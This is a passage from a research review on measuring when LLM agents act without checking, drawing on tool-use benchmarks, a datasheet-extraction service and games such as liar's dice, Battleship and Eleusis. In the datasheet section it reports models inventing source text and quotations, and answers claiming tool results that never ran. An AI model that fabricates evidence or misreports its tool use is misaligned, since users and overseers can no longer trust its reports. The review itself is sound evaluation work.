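| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |

Almost all of Qwen3.6-27B's failures were skipped calls. About a third of GPT-5.4-Mini's failures came after a call, so getting it to call tools more often would not fix those.

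Llama-3.1-70B made valid calls on about 76% of the tasks that required a tool and 78% of those that didn't, so whether it called a tool had almost nothing to do with whether the task required one. Its total is still close to that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because needless calls don't count against the main score.

The Tool-Skip rate is close to a blind-action rate, but it includes refusals, and a model that declines to answer hasn't acted blindly. The controls are also easy to recognize, because the finance prompt tells the model to call a tool for specific values and to answer directly when the user says something like "explain X". The near-zero needless-call rates of most models therefore show that they can follow a clear rule, but not how they would do on a sum they sometimes get wrong.

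### When a missing call is misleading

An agent with no calls in its log may never have had access to the tool. A developer might have left the tool off the list, or a setting might have blocked it. OpenTelemetry has a field for the tools offered with each request, but advises against filling it in by default because it can be large, so the tester has to switch it on. A typical sign of a blocked tool is that the agent makes no calls, even on questions it couldn't answer unaided. The count should exclude bids made without access to the tool.

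The agent may also have tried to make a call that the harness did not run. In Gurram's tests of altered calls, no tool call was executed in 469 runs of commercial models. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the request. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with the model's built-in calling format.

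Ye and Lin had a related problem with Qwen3.6-27B, which would plan in its reasoning to submit its answer through a tool but then end its turn without doing so. Runs failed 23% of the time with reasoning on and 1.3% with it off.

The tester can find these cases by searching the model's raw output for requests with no matching entry in the execution log. A bid after a failed call is still unchecked, because the agent learned nothing from the call, but it should have its own column. If 50 of the 150 blind bids in the example followed failed calls, the blind-action rate would still be 60%, but the remedy for a third of those bids would be to fix the calling format rather than make the agent more cautious.

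Sometimes the agent's context already contains the answer, either from an earlier check or because the prompt gave the odds. To find these cases, the tester can search the context preceding each unchecked bid for the relevant value, and should count any bid where it appears as not needing a check.

It is harder to tell when the model has worked out the odds in its reasoning. On the engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), Claude Sonnet 5 used an optional code interpreter two-thirds of the time, but its scores stayed within 0.05 of its scores without one, so it could evidently do most of the calculations itself.

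The reasoning that would confirm this is often hidden. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) notes that OpenAI bills for its models' internal reasoning but doesn't reveal the text, and that the summary it may provide is often empty. The best evidence is therefore how well the same model does without the tool. Those runs must use the same reasoning setting as the test, because a model may get sums right only with reasoning switched on.

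Finally, a model's answer may report tool results when no tool call was executed. Gurram found such answers in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, largely because of the harness problem above. These figures are minimums, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge found.

Scoring the text of the answer can make this behavior look like success. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when the test checked for words from a reference text, but 5.6% when it checked the tool calls, their arguments and the values returned. Soni left two small models out of the main ranking because neither made any clean calls on the tasks that required one. Some of the two models' answers still attributed plausible figures to a named tool.

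### Correct answers from an unopened datasheet

Ye and Lin found a claim of this kind while choosing models for a service at the chipmaker Infineon. The service extracts figures, such as a pressure sensor's supply voltage, from manufacturers' datasheets. They tested models on 25 figures from three components and scored fidelity, meaning whether the extracted value matched the datasheet. A version of Qwen got all 25 figures right without opening a datasheet, and it made up source text to support its answers.

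The cause was a setting that required answers in a fixed format. On Anthropic's models, the format applied only to the final response. The software running Qwen enforced it from the first word, so the model could not begin a tool call. After Ye and Lin removed the setting and had the model submit its answer through a tool, Qwen started reading the datasheets.

Qwen probably got the values right because they were in its prompt. A later code review found that the prompts from this period included the correct value, the source text and the scoring tolerance. In a separate test with no document tools, a newer Qwen model answered 5 of the 25 questions and got none right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 17 and got 7 right, probably from memory, but it invented a quotation for each of the 7.

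Ye and Lin then wrote two rules to detect such runs from the call log. One flags an agent that never navigated the datasheet. The other flags an agent that navigated it but never searched the text or extracted a table. The rules caught all 50 faults that the researchers planted with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this was guaranteed because they planted each fault by withholding the tools whose use the rules check.

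The rules also raised no false alarms on 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. Those runs repeatedly covered the same 25 figures. If each figure is counted once, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true false-alarm rate is about 11%. The limit would be 1.4% if all 207 runs were independent.

Neither rule can detect an agent that reads the wrong document. In another 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the tools returned either nothing or text from an unrelated datasheet. The agents declined to answer in 92 runs and gave wrong answers in the other 8, including 6 that accurately reported the wrong datasheet's contents. Their logs contained all the calls the rules require. To catch these cases, a tester has to record which document each call opened and compare it with the one the question was about.

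Automatic rules also need some manual trace reading as a backup. In live use, the rules raised no flags across 14 jobs, and a person had discovered the original failure by reading a trace.

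## What games show about acting without evidence

Games are useful for studying blind action because a tester can often calculate what the agent should believe and do at each move, instead of judging the agent by whether it won.

Some game studies do not measure checking. The card and dice games that Kingston and colleagues used, a chess variant with a hidden target, and an auction game called Cattle Trade gave agents no option to check, so those studies measure only how well an agent uses what it can already see. In Battleship, a grid world and the card game Eleusis, agents could gather more information before committing, so the results are directly relevant to skipped checks. None of the results is a blind-action rate, because calculating one would also require labeling whether each decision needed a check.

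### Calculating the right belief

Suppose two players have one die each in liar's dice. The agent holds a two, and the opponent opens with "at least one four". Before the bid, the chance that the opponent held a four was 1/6. Suppose the opponent always makes this bid with a four and makes it one time in five with any other face. By Bayes' rule:

P(opponent has a four, given the bid) = (1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 5/6 × 1/5) = 1/2

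An agent that ignored the bid would estimate an 83% chance of winning a challenge, when the true chance is 50%. The tester can find the best action, whatever the dice turn out to be, by comparing the value of challenging with the value of each possible raise.

The calculation requires knowing how the opponent plays. Kingston and colleagues get a reference strategy from CFR+, an algorithm that plays a game against itself many times and shifts toward the actions that would have done better. The result is close to an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching strategy. An opponent who knew the reference strategy exactly could gain at most 0.013% of the game's largest payoff.

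They tested three open models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. All three date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The five games were one-die liar's dice, two simplified forms of poker (Kuhn and Leduc), the bidding game Goofspiel with four cards, and Dark Hex on a 2 × 2 board. Each model faced four opponents: one that always bets, one trained by reinforcement learning, one that plays the reference strategy, and one that works out the best response to what it has seen. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the last opponent used a fixed policy instead. The models made about 1.19 million decisions without memory of earlier hands.

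### How to calculate the state-blind share

Kingston and colleagues measure how often a model's action stays the same when its situation changes. They group decisions in which the model had the same legal actions and the same seat (first or second to move). If a group contains at least two different prompts and the model always chose the same action, they count every decision in the group as blind. They leave out groups with only one distinct prompt, because the model had no chance to respond to a change.

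Here is an invented set of 20 decisions in one-die liar's dice:

| Situation | Agent's die | Agent's action | Decisions | State-blind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the bidding | Every face from one to six | Always bids "one four" | 10 | Yes |
| After the opponent bids "one four" | Two or five | Challenges with a two, bids "one five" with a five | 6 | No |
| After the opponent bids "two threes" | Always a one | Always challenges | 4 | Left out |

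The share is 10/(10 + 6), or 62.5%.

The measure is coarse, and a low share doesn't mean that the agent uses its information well. If the agent had opened with "one six" whenever it held a six and "one four" otherwise, it would no longer have taken the same action throughout the first group, and the share would have dropped from 62.5% to zero. A high share isn't always a fault, because the best action is sometimes the same in every situation, so Kingston and colleagues also calculate the reference strategy's share on the same groups of decisions.

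In liar's dice, the comparison changes the picture for one of the three models. The ranges cover the four opponents, with no memory and at temperature 0, where a model always produces its most likely next word:

| Model | Model's state-blind share | Reference strategy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24–28% | 15–22% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 26–39% | 2–4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 60–64% | 0–3% |

Qwen and OLMo have similar shares, but the reference strategy also repeated itself in most of the situations where Qwen did. OLMo and Mistral repeated themselves where a good player would not have.

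The order in which the prompt listed the legal bids also had a large effect on which bid the models made. When Kingston and colleagues reversed it, Qwen's usual bid stayed the same in 76% of the situations they compared, OLMo's in 16% and Mistral's in 8%.

### Ten pairings in which the action never changed

Three models, five games and four opponents make 60 combinations, which Kingston and colleagues call cells. In 14 of them the model never saw two different prompts in the same group, and in another 8 the reference strategy never varied. In the remaining 38 cells, the model had the chance to vary its action and a good player would have done so.

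In 10 of the 38 cells, the model's action never varied with the situation. Five of these are OLMo's, including its cells against all four opponents in Kuhn poker. In that game each player gets one card from a deck of three and chooses whether to bet, so OLMo made the same choice with the best card as with the worst. Four are Mistral's, all in Leduc poker, and one is Qwen's, in Goofspiel. In another 8 cells, the action varied in every group. In the remaining 20, including all the liar's dice cells, it varied in some groups but not all.

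These results depend heavily on the test settings. At temperature 0.2, which adds a little randomness to the choice of words, the number of cells with a share of 100% fell from 16 of the 46 that could be assessed to 5 of 50. (These counts include cells where the reference strategy never varied.) OLMo's share in Kuhn poker fell from 100% to zero. Some of this drop may not be an improvement, because one random deviation can stop a whole group from counting as blind. An earlier version of the prompt also produced nearly the opposite result in Kuhn poker, with Mistral at 100% and OLMo between 0% and 37%. OLMo therefore shouldn't be described as a model that ignores its cards in general, since it did so with one prompt at one temperature setting.

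Kingston and colleagues also tested the models with two levels of memory, either a running summary of past hands or that summary plus a transcript of recent hands. A related measure, which pools both seats, fell in 9 of the 13 combinations of model and game in which it had room to fall. Mistral's share in liar's dice was 62% with no memory, 66% with the summary and about zero with both the summary and the transcript. The models may have learned from the earlier hands, but any longer prompt might have disrupted a fixed habit. The researchers did not run a control with the same amount of irrelevant text. At temperature 0.2, only 4 of the 15 combinations showed a supported fall.

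### What the models said they believed

After each action, Kingston and colleagues used a separate prompt to ask the model for the probability of each possibility for the opponent's hidden information. They compared its answers with the correct probabilities using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The models' average distances were 0.25 to 0.29. That is better than the roughly 0.35 a player would have scored by giving every possibility the same probability, but worse than the 0.17 to 0.18 it would have scored by stating the correct starting odds and never updating them based on the opponent's actions.

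The correct probabilities in that comparison assume that the opponent plays the reference strategy, but only one of the four opponents does. A model that correctly worked out that it was facing the always-bet opponent would therefore lose marks.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found a similar weakness in poker with Llama-3.1-70B, a larger but also old model. Across 1,084 stated beliefs, the model's estimates were closer to odds based on the cards alone than to odds that also used the opponent's actions, but only by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

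A model can also state one belief and act on another. In liar's dice, Qwen's action was a best response to its own stated belief 44% of the time, compared with 14% for a random choice. The rate was 18% for Mistral, against 11% for chance, and 9% for OLMo, against 13%. The prompt used to elicit beliefs described an opponent who could not be exploited, while the prompt used to elicit actions described no particular opponent, so the wording may explain some of the mismatch.

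### Withheld scores and the value of information

An agent that always makes the same bid will sometimes agree with its stated belief by coincidence. Kingston and colleagues therefore reject a belief score if the data are too thin or malformed, if the model never saw different situations, or if it gave one action and one belief throughout a group in which the correct belief changed. They still report each rejected score, with the reason. Of 180 belief scores at temperature 0 without memory, they accepted 123. They rejected most of the rest because the opponent played every hand the same way, so the model had nothing new to respond to.

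Dark Hex is the only one of the five games in which players can get information by giving something up. Each player tries to connect two sides of the board without seeing the other's stones. The test scores a model from 0 to 1 on how much of the available value of information it captures, and random play scores 0.33 to 0.41.

A 2 × 2 board is evidently too small to test whether a model seeks information when it should. Qwen scored a perfect 1.00 without memory, but only because it repeated a single policy that happened to work. With the full transcript, its play varied and it scored 0.39, about the same as random play. Mistral scored 0.43 at every memory level. OLMo reached positions where the score applied only when it had the transcript, and then it also repeated one policy. Even the reference strategy scored 0.37, because it almost never reached the relevant positions and played at random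 when it did.

### One correct capture in 62

The chess variant Regent Chess tests a different kind of mistake, acting confidently without evidence. Each side has a secret royal piece, the Regent, and wins by capturing the opponent's. The king is the Regent at first, but from their fourth turn players can secretly transfer the role to another piece, and can do so again after 15 more moves. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had language models play against a fixed program. On every turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for where the opponent's Regent was, and the software recorded the true location.

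Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares where it had estimated at least a 50% chance of finding the Regent, and one of them was correct. The first batch of games produced no correct captures out of 22, and a second batch, run to test that result, produced 1 out of 40.

Other models did better, though on very small samples:

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures | Rate | 95% interval |
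|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 2% | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 4,096-token limit | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 16,384-token limit | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22–79% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically clear. The two Gemini 3 Flash rows show the same model with different output length limits, so the ranking may partly reflect how much reasoning each model could produce.

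The model had no check available that would have settled the question, so the 1 in 62 shouldn't be read as blind action. Joshi found that once players could move the Regent, no method he tried reliably beat a uniform guess, including a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state, largely because the opposing program timed its transfers almost at random. Gemini should have stated low confidence, and an agent that used that confidence to decide when to look again would have had no reason to look again.

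A capture can be a good move even when the belief behind it is wrong, because taking a piece is often good chess whether or not it is the Regent. In 74% of the 91 captures where Gemini had named at least two possible squares for the Regent, it took a piece on a square it hadn't named, about what chance would produce. The prompt asked only for the most likely squares, so Gemini may have considered some of the others possible but less likely.

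One of these captures won a game. Gemini had put a 70% probability on the Regent being on one square, 20% on another and 0% on a third. It took the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so the game would count as a success in a win rate.

### Bidding more money than the agent has

The auction game in *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) includes a mistake that is much easier to identify, which is bidding more money than the player has. Four players bid for animal cards and try to collect sets of four. The prompt tells each agent how much money it has, but the game doesn't stop it from bidding more. If it overbids, the other players learn how much it has and the auction starts again. An agent can avoid this without a tool by comparing two numbers in the prompt.

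Müller and Müller also counted self-bids, where an agent that already has the highest bid raises it although nobody has bid against it. They compared seven language models with three simple hand-written programs:

| Player | Auctions with an overbid | Bids that were self-bids |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.35% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43% | 4.8% |
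| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.47% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.49% | 75.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.20% | 78.5% |
| Three hand-written programs | 0.00% | 58.7–67.0% |

Overbidding is a clear failure to use visible information, but it was rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite overbid most often and finished last, while Gemini 3 Flash never overbid and finished first.

Self-bidding was far more common, but it is poor evidence of a fault. The hand-written programs did it on most of their bids, and two of them beat most of the language models. An auction ends only when every bidder passes in the same round, so a player may raise its own leading bid because it expects a rival to return. In one auction DeepSeek raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds with no competition, apparently because it didn't notice that it was already winning, though Müller and Müller point out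 that even this could have been deliberate.

Most of the models were cheap and ran at low reasoning effort, and Sonnet played only 14 games. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a more capable model would overbid at higher reasoning effort.

### Asking a question or taking a shot

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of Battleship in which a player chooses between checking and acting. The player has to find ships hidden on a grid, and on each turn either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question to a partner who can see the whole board.

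The value of a question depends on how uncertain its answer is. If the partner is reliable and "yes" has probability p, the expected information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A yes-or-no question gives 1 bit of information on average if the chance of a "yes" is 50%, 0.47 bits if the chance is 90%, and none if the player already knows the answer. Grand and colleagues estimate the chance of a "yes" by sampling many possible boards that fit what the player has seen. They also adjust for the partner's mistakes.

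They then compare asking with shooting, using a discount γ for the delay much as Ding and colleagues do for searches. The agent should ask if

γ × (expected chance of a hit on the next shot, after the answer) > (chance of a hit now)

Suppose the best shot has a 30% chance of a hit and a good question would raise that to an average of 40%. With γ at 0.9, the left side is 0.9 × 40% = 36%, which is more than 30%, so the agent should ask. With γ at 0.7, it is only 28%, so the agent should shoot. Because the rule covers only one turn ahead, an agent that follows it can miss a question that would help later.

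In the game, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's were expected to provide no information. GPT-5, a stronger model, matched or exceeded average human performance. People who asked more questions tended to find the ships more accurately, with a correlation of 0.68, though better players may just have used more of their available questions.

### Scanning before moving

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game where checking uses energy. The agents must collect three keys and then leave through a door. They see only the 5 × 5 area around them, sometimes with errors. They can use energy to SCAN, which widens the view for one step, or to MEASURE, which reveals what is on nearby hidden tiles. They can also INTERACT with an unknown tile to find out what it does, which may produce a key or a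 hazard.

GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, then almost stopped. GPT-5 mini scanned and measured far more than the other models. Qwen3-235B, which ran without extended reasoning, hardly used either action and spent much of its energy interacting with tiles.

Checking early is sensible because the agent knows least then, but in this game the results go out of date. The rules for movement and energy shift every 25 steps, the agent may jump to another place every 50 steps, and hazards spread throughout. An agent that checks only at the start could therefore be acting on outdated information about the grid. However, it's impossible to tell how much of the later movement was blind without labels for which steps needed a new scan.

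The success rates don't settle whether more checking would have helped. Each model played 50 games at each grid size:

| Model | Success on 6 × 6 | Success on 8 × 8 | Success on 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3 checked least and almost always failed, but its lack of extended reasoning could explain both. Among the other four models, GPT-5 mini checked most but had the lowest success rate on the two smaller grids. Its successful games took the fewest steps, averaging 23 on the smallest grid compared with 31 to 43 for the other three. These averages exclude failed games, so its lower step count may partly reflect which games it won.

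The best evidence that an agent checked according to need comes from a separate test in which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka changed only the proportion of hidden tiles. As that proportion increased, GPT-5 mini's use of MEASURE rose steadily from none to an average of 2.6 times per game. There were only five games at each level, but a tester would want to see the same pattern in an agent with an odds tool, with no calls when there is nothing to find out and more calls as uncertainty grows.

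### Guessing the rule too early or too late

Eleusis is a card game about discovering a secret rule, such as "colors must alternate". *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) turns it into a one-player test. On each turn, the model plays a card and learns whether the rule allows that card. The model also states its best current theory of the rule and its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to make a formal guess. Guessing is the committing action, and waiting to see the result of another card is the check.

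A round lasts up to 30 turns and has a simple score:

Score = 31 − turns taken − 2 × wrong guesses

A model that finds the rule on turn 12 after one wrong guess scores 31 − 12 − 2 = 17. Each extra turn lowers the score by 1 point, and each wrong guess lowers it by 2. If a model's theory has probability p of being right, guessing now is better than waiting another turn when p > 2(1 − p), so the model should guess when p is above about 67%.

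Louapre's boldness index compares the points lost by guessing too early with those lost by guessing too late:

Boldness index = 2 × wrong guesses − turns spent waiting with the right theory

GPT-5.2 made only 0.28 wrong guesses per round, but waited an average of 3.5 turns after finding the right rule. Its index is 2 × 0.28 − 3.5, or about −2.9, which means it was too cautious. It solved 95% of the rounds, but the delays held its average score to about 15 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 17.0. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 were at the reckless end, with many wrong guesses.

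An index near zero doesn't always mean good judgment. Gemini 3 Flash at its low reasoning setting lost about 2 points per round to wrong guesses and another 2 to delay. These losses cancel out in the index, so it gets the same index as a player who made neither mistake. The two losses should be reported separately, for the same reason as the blind-action and needless-call rates.

The measure of delay also relies on hindsight. A model that is 50% sure of its theory should wait, but if the theory turns out to be right, the index counts the wait as a loss. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent overcaution may have been reasonable given what it knew at the time.

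All the models were overconfident. When their stated confidence was 80%, they were often right only about 20% of the time, although GPT-5.2's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy. Most models rarely guessed until their stated confidence reached 80% or 90%, which partly offset the overconfidence. At its low setting, Gemini 3 Flash guessed only a third of the time even at 90% stated confidence. If a developer corrected a model's overconfidence without also lowering the confidence level at which it guesses, the model might become too cautious.

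Louapre tested 12 model set-ups on 26 rules, three times each, with no human comparison. Every test used the same prompt, so the results can't show whether a different instruction would have made the reckless models wait.

### Results on newer models

Most of the models above have since been replaced by stronger ones. The closest recent evidence comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026), which studies matching pennies with an optional tool. Two players each choose one of two sides, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The payoffs are unequal, so a good player has to choose each side with a particular frequency but in no predictable order. The tool makes this easier by drawing a random number.

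Anthropic's Haiku used the optional random-draw tool in 2,139 of 2,160 decisions, or 99%. Another model, Luna, used it 85% of the time in two versions of the game. Qwen3.8 used it 96% of the time in one version but 62% in two others. These models are therefore not generally reluctant to call an optional tool during a game. But a random draw gives the agent no information about its opponent or the odds, so frequent use doesn't show that they would check before a risky bid.

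With the tool available, the average gap between Luna's choices and the ideal frequencies fell from 19.5 to 4.8 percentage points. *Do Language Models Mix?* cautions that the draw alone may not explain the drop, since access to the tool also added a paragraph to the prompt and gave the model another chance to respond. Comparing decisions with and without a tool call wouldn't isolate the draw's effect, because the model chose when to call the tool.

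The other late-2026 results are about winning. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports tests by the research group Epoch AI on a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting up a tower. Leading models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though months earlier they could barely win at all. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* describes a hobbyist's agent that calculates in Python and has repeatedly beaten the hardest difficulty of Balatro, a solo game based on poker hands. These results make constant blind action unlikely, but a strong player could still win while skipping checks on many moves.

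## What changes when the probabilities are supplied

An agent that skips the odds tool and loses might have lost anyway, because it may also be bad at using odds. A tester can separate the two problems by putting the probabilities in the prompt. If the agent's bids improve a lot, it mostly lacked information. If they barely change, calling the tool more often probably wouldn't have helped much either.

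### Five versions of the same decision

The full test gives one model the same liar's dice positions in five versions:

| Version | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| No tool | Its own dice and the bids so far |
| Optional tool | The same, plus an odds tool that it may call |
| Forced call | The same tool, which it must call before every bid |
| Correct odds | The optional tool, plus the right odds in the prompt |
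| False odds | The optional tool, plus wrong odds in the same layout |

Each run must start afresh so the agent can't carry anything over from another version. The tool stays available in the last two versions so the tester can see whether the agent still calls it.

An agent that is given the correct odds will probably call the tool less, which is fine. In the earlier invented example, the agent made a relevant call before 130 of its 400 bids. Suppose that putting the correct odds in the prompt cut that number to 20. The unchecked-action rate would rise from 67.5% to 95%, but none of the unchecked bids would be blind, because the agent would already have the information the tool provides. With no blind bids to count, the tester has to compare the quality of the bids instead.

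The false odds show whether the agent uses the numbers at all. Suppose it holds two fours and the prompt puts the chance of "at least four fours" at 59.8%, when it is really 19.6%. An agent that relies on the prompt will make the bid and lose 0.608 on average, at the earlier payoffs of +1 and −1. An agent that works out the odds itself, or calls the tool to confirm them, will decline. Relying on the prompt isn't necessarily a fault, since the agent may have no reason to doubt it, as with a faulty tool result. If the agent bids the same way whatever odds the prompt gives, the correct odds can't be helping it.

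### Splitting the loss

Suppose the tester scores each bid by how far its expected payoff falls short of the best available move, and gets these invented averages:

| Version | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No tool | 0.20 |
| Optional tool | 0.15 |
| Forced call | 0.06 |
| Correct odds | 0.05 |
| False odds | 0.30 |

The loss of 0.15 with the optional tool then has three parts:

Not looking = 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09

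Handling the call = 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01

Misusing known odds = 0.05

Most of this agent's loss comes from skipping the tool, so a developer should work on getting it to make the call. If the loss with a forced call had been 0.14 instead, only 0.01 would come from skipping the tool. Another 0.09 would come from mistakes in using it, such as entering the wrong number of dice or misreading the result. Reminders to use the tool would then reduce the loss very little.

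The false odds raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.30, so this agent used the numbers in its prompt. If it had ignored them, it would have lost about 0.15 with both the correct and the false odds, the same as with the optional tool alone.

The three parts always add up to 0.15, but the labels are right only if the versions differ in nothing else. A call returns the odds of one bid, so a prompt that lists the odds of every legal bid gives the agent more information than a single call would, and the tester will attribute too much of the loss to handling the call. Forcing a call can also lower the score, as it did for the small Llama model that scored worse when it used its calculator more. The "not looking" part would then be negative. The last 0.05 covers everything the odds don't determine, including what the opponent's bids reveal and when to bluff.

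Measuring the small parts takes a lot of data. If the difference in loss between two versions of a position has a standard deviation of 0.3, then 400 independent positions give a 95% margin of about ±0.03, which is too wide to distinguish a difference of 0.01 from zero. A margin of ±0.01 would take about 3,500 positions.

None of the six studies below runs this test in full or reports how often agents act without a call both with and without the odds in their prompt. But they do show what agents do with information they didn't have to ask for, and one shows what happens when that information is invented.

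### Two games in which supplied information helped

The biggest improvement was in Clue, a board game in which players work out which suspect, weapon and room cards are in a sealed envelope. On each turn, a player names one card of each kind, and another player who holds any of them must privately show one. Players have to remember what they have seen and what they can infer, since a player who shows nothing holds none of the three cards.

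In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026), three GPT-4o-mini agents and three Gemini 2.5 Flash agents played together. In some games, software kept a grid for each agent, marking every possible holder of every card "yes", "no" or "maybe". On every turn, the software updated the grid and put it in the agent's prompt with an instruction to treat it as authoritative. Ansell and Toney-Wails call the grid a tool, but the agents never had to request it, so the experiment tests the effect of supplied information rather than optional tool use.

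They scored each final accusation by the share of the three envelope cards it got right, over six games with no grids and six in which every agent had one:

| Model | Without the grid | With the grid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The agents without a grid scored only slightly above 0.15, the average for someone guessing at random before seeing any cards. Yet their games ran for up to 20 rounds, and by the end they had seen nearly all of the 18 cards outside the envelope. The agents with a grid finished within 11 rounds, after seeing about 14. The agents without a grid had trouble keeping track of what they had learned, and more checking would not have solved that problem.

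The grid also showed an agent when only one solution was left, but agents often kept investigating. On average, the accusation that ended the game came 11.1 turns after a GPT-4o-mini agent first had this signal and 8.2 turns after a Gemini agent did, with six turns to a round. This extra investigation is the opposite of blind action, and it can hurt an agent in a race to accuse first.

Six more games mixed four agents without a grid and two with one. The agents without a grid now scored 0.89 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.92 (Gemini), and the GPT-4o-mini agents with a grid did worse, at 0.78. Ansell and Toney-Wails suggest that the agents with a grid made more informative suggestions, which helped everyone. Someone who compared only the players within these games might conclude that the grid was nearly useless. A tester should therefore try different versions in separate games against a fixed opponent,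 not in the same game.

The other game is Liar's Poker, a relative of liar's dice in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hands. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used a small version with two players, each holding three digits between 1 and 3. They trained a neural network called Solly through self-play, then had language models play against it. Without help, GPT-4.1 lost 60% of 1,000 hands and OpenAI's o3 lost 55%. Both models based their bids on probabilities for the unseen digits and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing, so more accurate odds would have fixed only part of the problem.

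Dewey and colleagues then added Solly's policy, the probability with which Solly would choose each move, to the prompt at every decision and told the models to consider it. They compared play with and without the policy for seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most did better with it, and some won money from Solly. Dewey and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' own reasoning added something, since a player who simply copied Solly should break even. This may be right, but most of these results come from only 200 hands. The standard error of o3's result over 1,000 hands was $3 per 100 hands, which implies about $7 per 100 hands over 200 hands. A player who breaks even in the long run could easily finish that far ahead.

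The models also reasoned less when they had the policy. GPT-5.4 went from 4,049 reasoning tokens per decision to 932, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 280 output tokens to 92. Of the seven, only Gemini 3.1 Pro used more, rising from 127 to 144. The prompt gave the models some of what they would otherwise have had to work out, so shorter reasoning does not show that they became careless, and neither would a fall in tool calls.

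Solly's policy gives the model a recommended move rather than odds. The recommendation accounts for bluffing, and the model doesn't have to turn a probability into a bid. The result therefore doesn't show that odds alone would have helped as much.

### Mistakes that remain when the odds are known

To measure how well a model uses odds, it helps to have a task in which the odds are all it needs. Suppose a bidder values an item at $100 and pays whatever it bids if it wins. The expected profit of a bid is (value − bid) × chance of winning:

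| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 50% | $20.00 |
| $75 | 70% | $17.50 |
| $90 | 90% | $9.00 |

The $60 bid is the best, although it is the least likely to win.

In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters menus like this one, with five or seven bids, and stated the formula in the prompt. They estimated the probabilities of winning from eBay closing prices for Palm Pilots, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches, and scored the models' bids on other auctions of the same products. A score of 1 means the model chose the most profitable bid on the menu every time. A calculator that applied the formula to the supplied probabilities scored 0.981, and random choice scored 0.711.

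| Model | No reasoning | Exactly 768 reasoning tokens | Free to stop, up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.775 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.718 | 0.829 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.763 | 0.907 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.749 | 0.916 | 0.980 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 0.740 | 0.897 | Not run |

The models did little better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they were given all the odds. With enough room to reason, the Qwen models came within 0.001 of the calculator. With a limit of 768 tokens, they were 0.065 to 0.074 behind it, largely because the limit cut them off before they had worked through the menu. A tester who set a similar limit in the dice test would attribute the loss to misusing known odds, and might wrongly conclude that the model can't use them.

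How the tester asks for the answer also affects the result. Khaleti and colleagues first asked Phi-4-mini for a choice while its reasoning section was still open, and it often picked a different bid from the one it had reached in its reasoning. When they closed the section before asking, the model made up 84% of the gap between its no-reasoning score and the calculator's, up from 41%.

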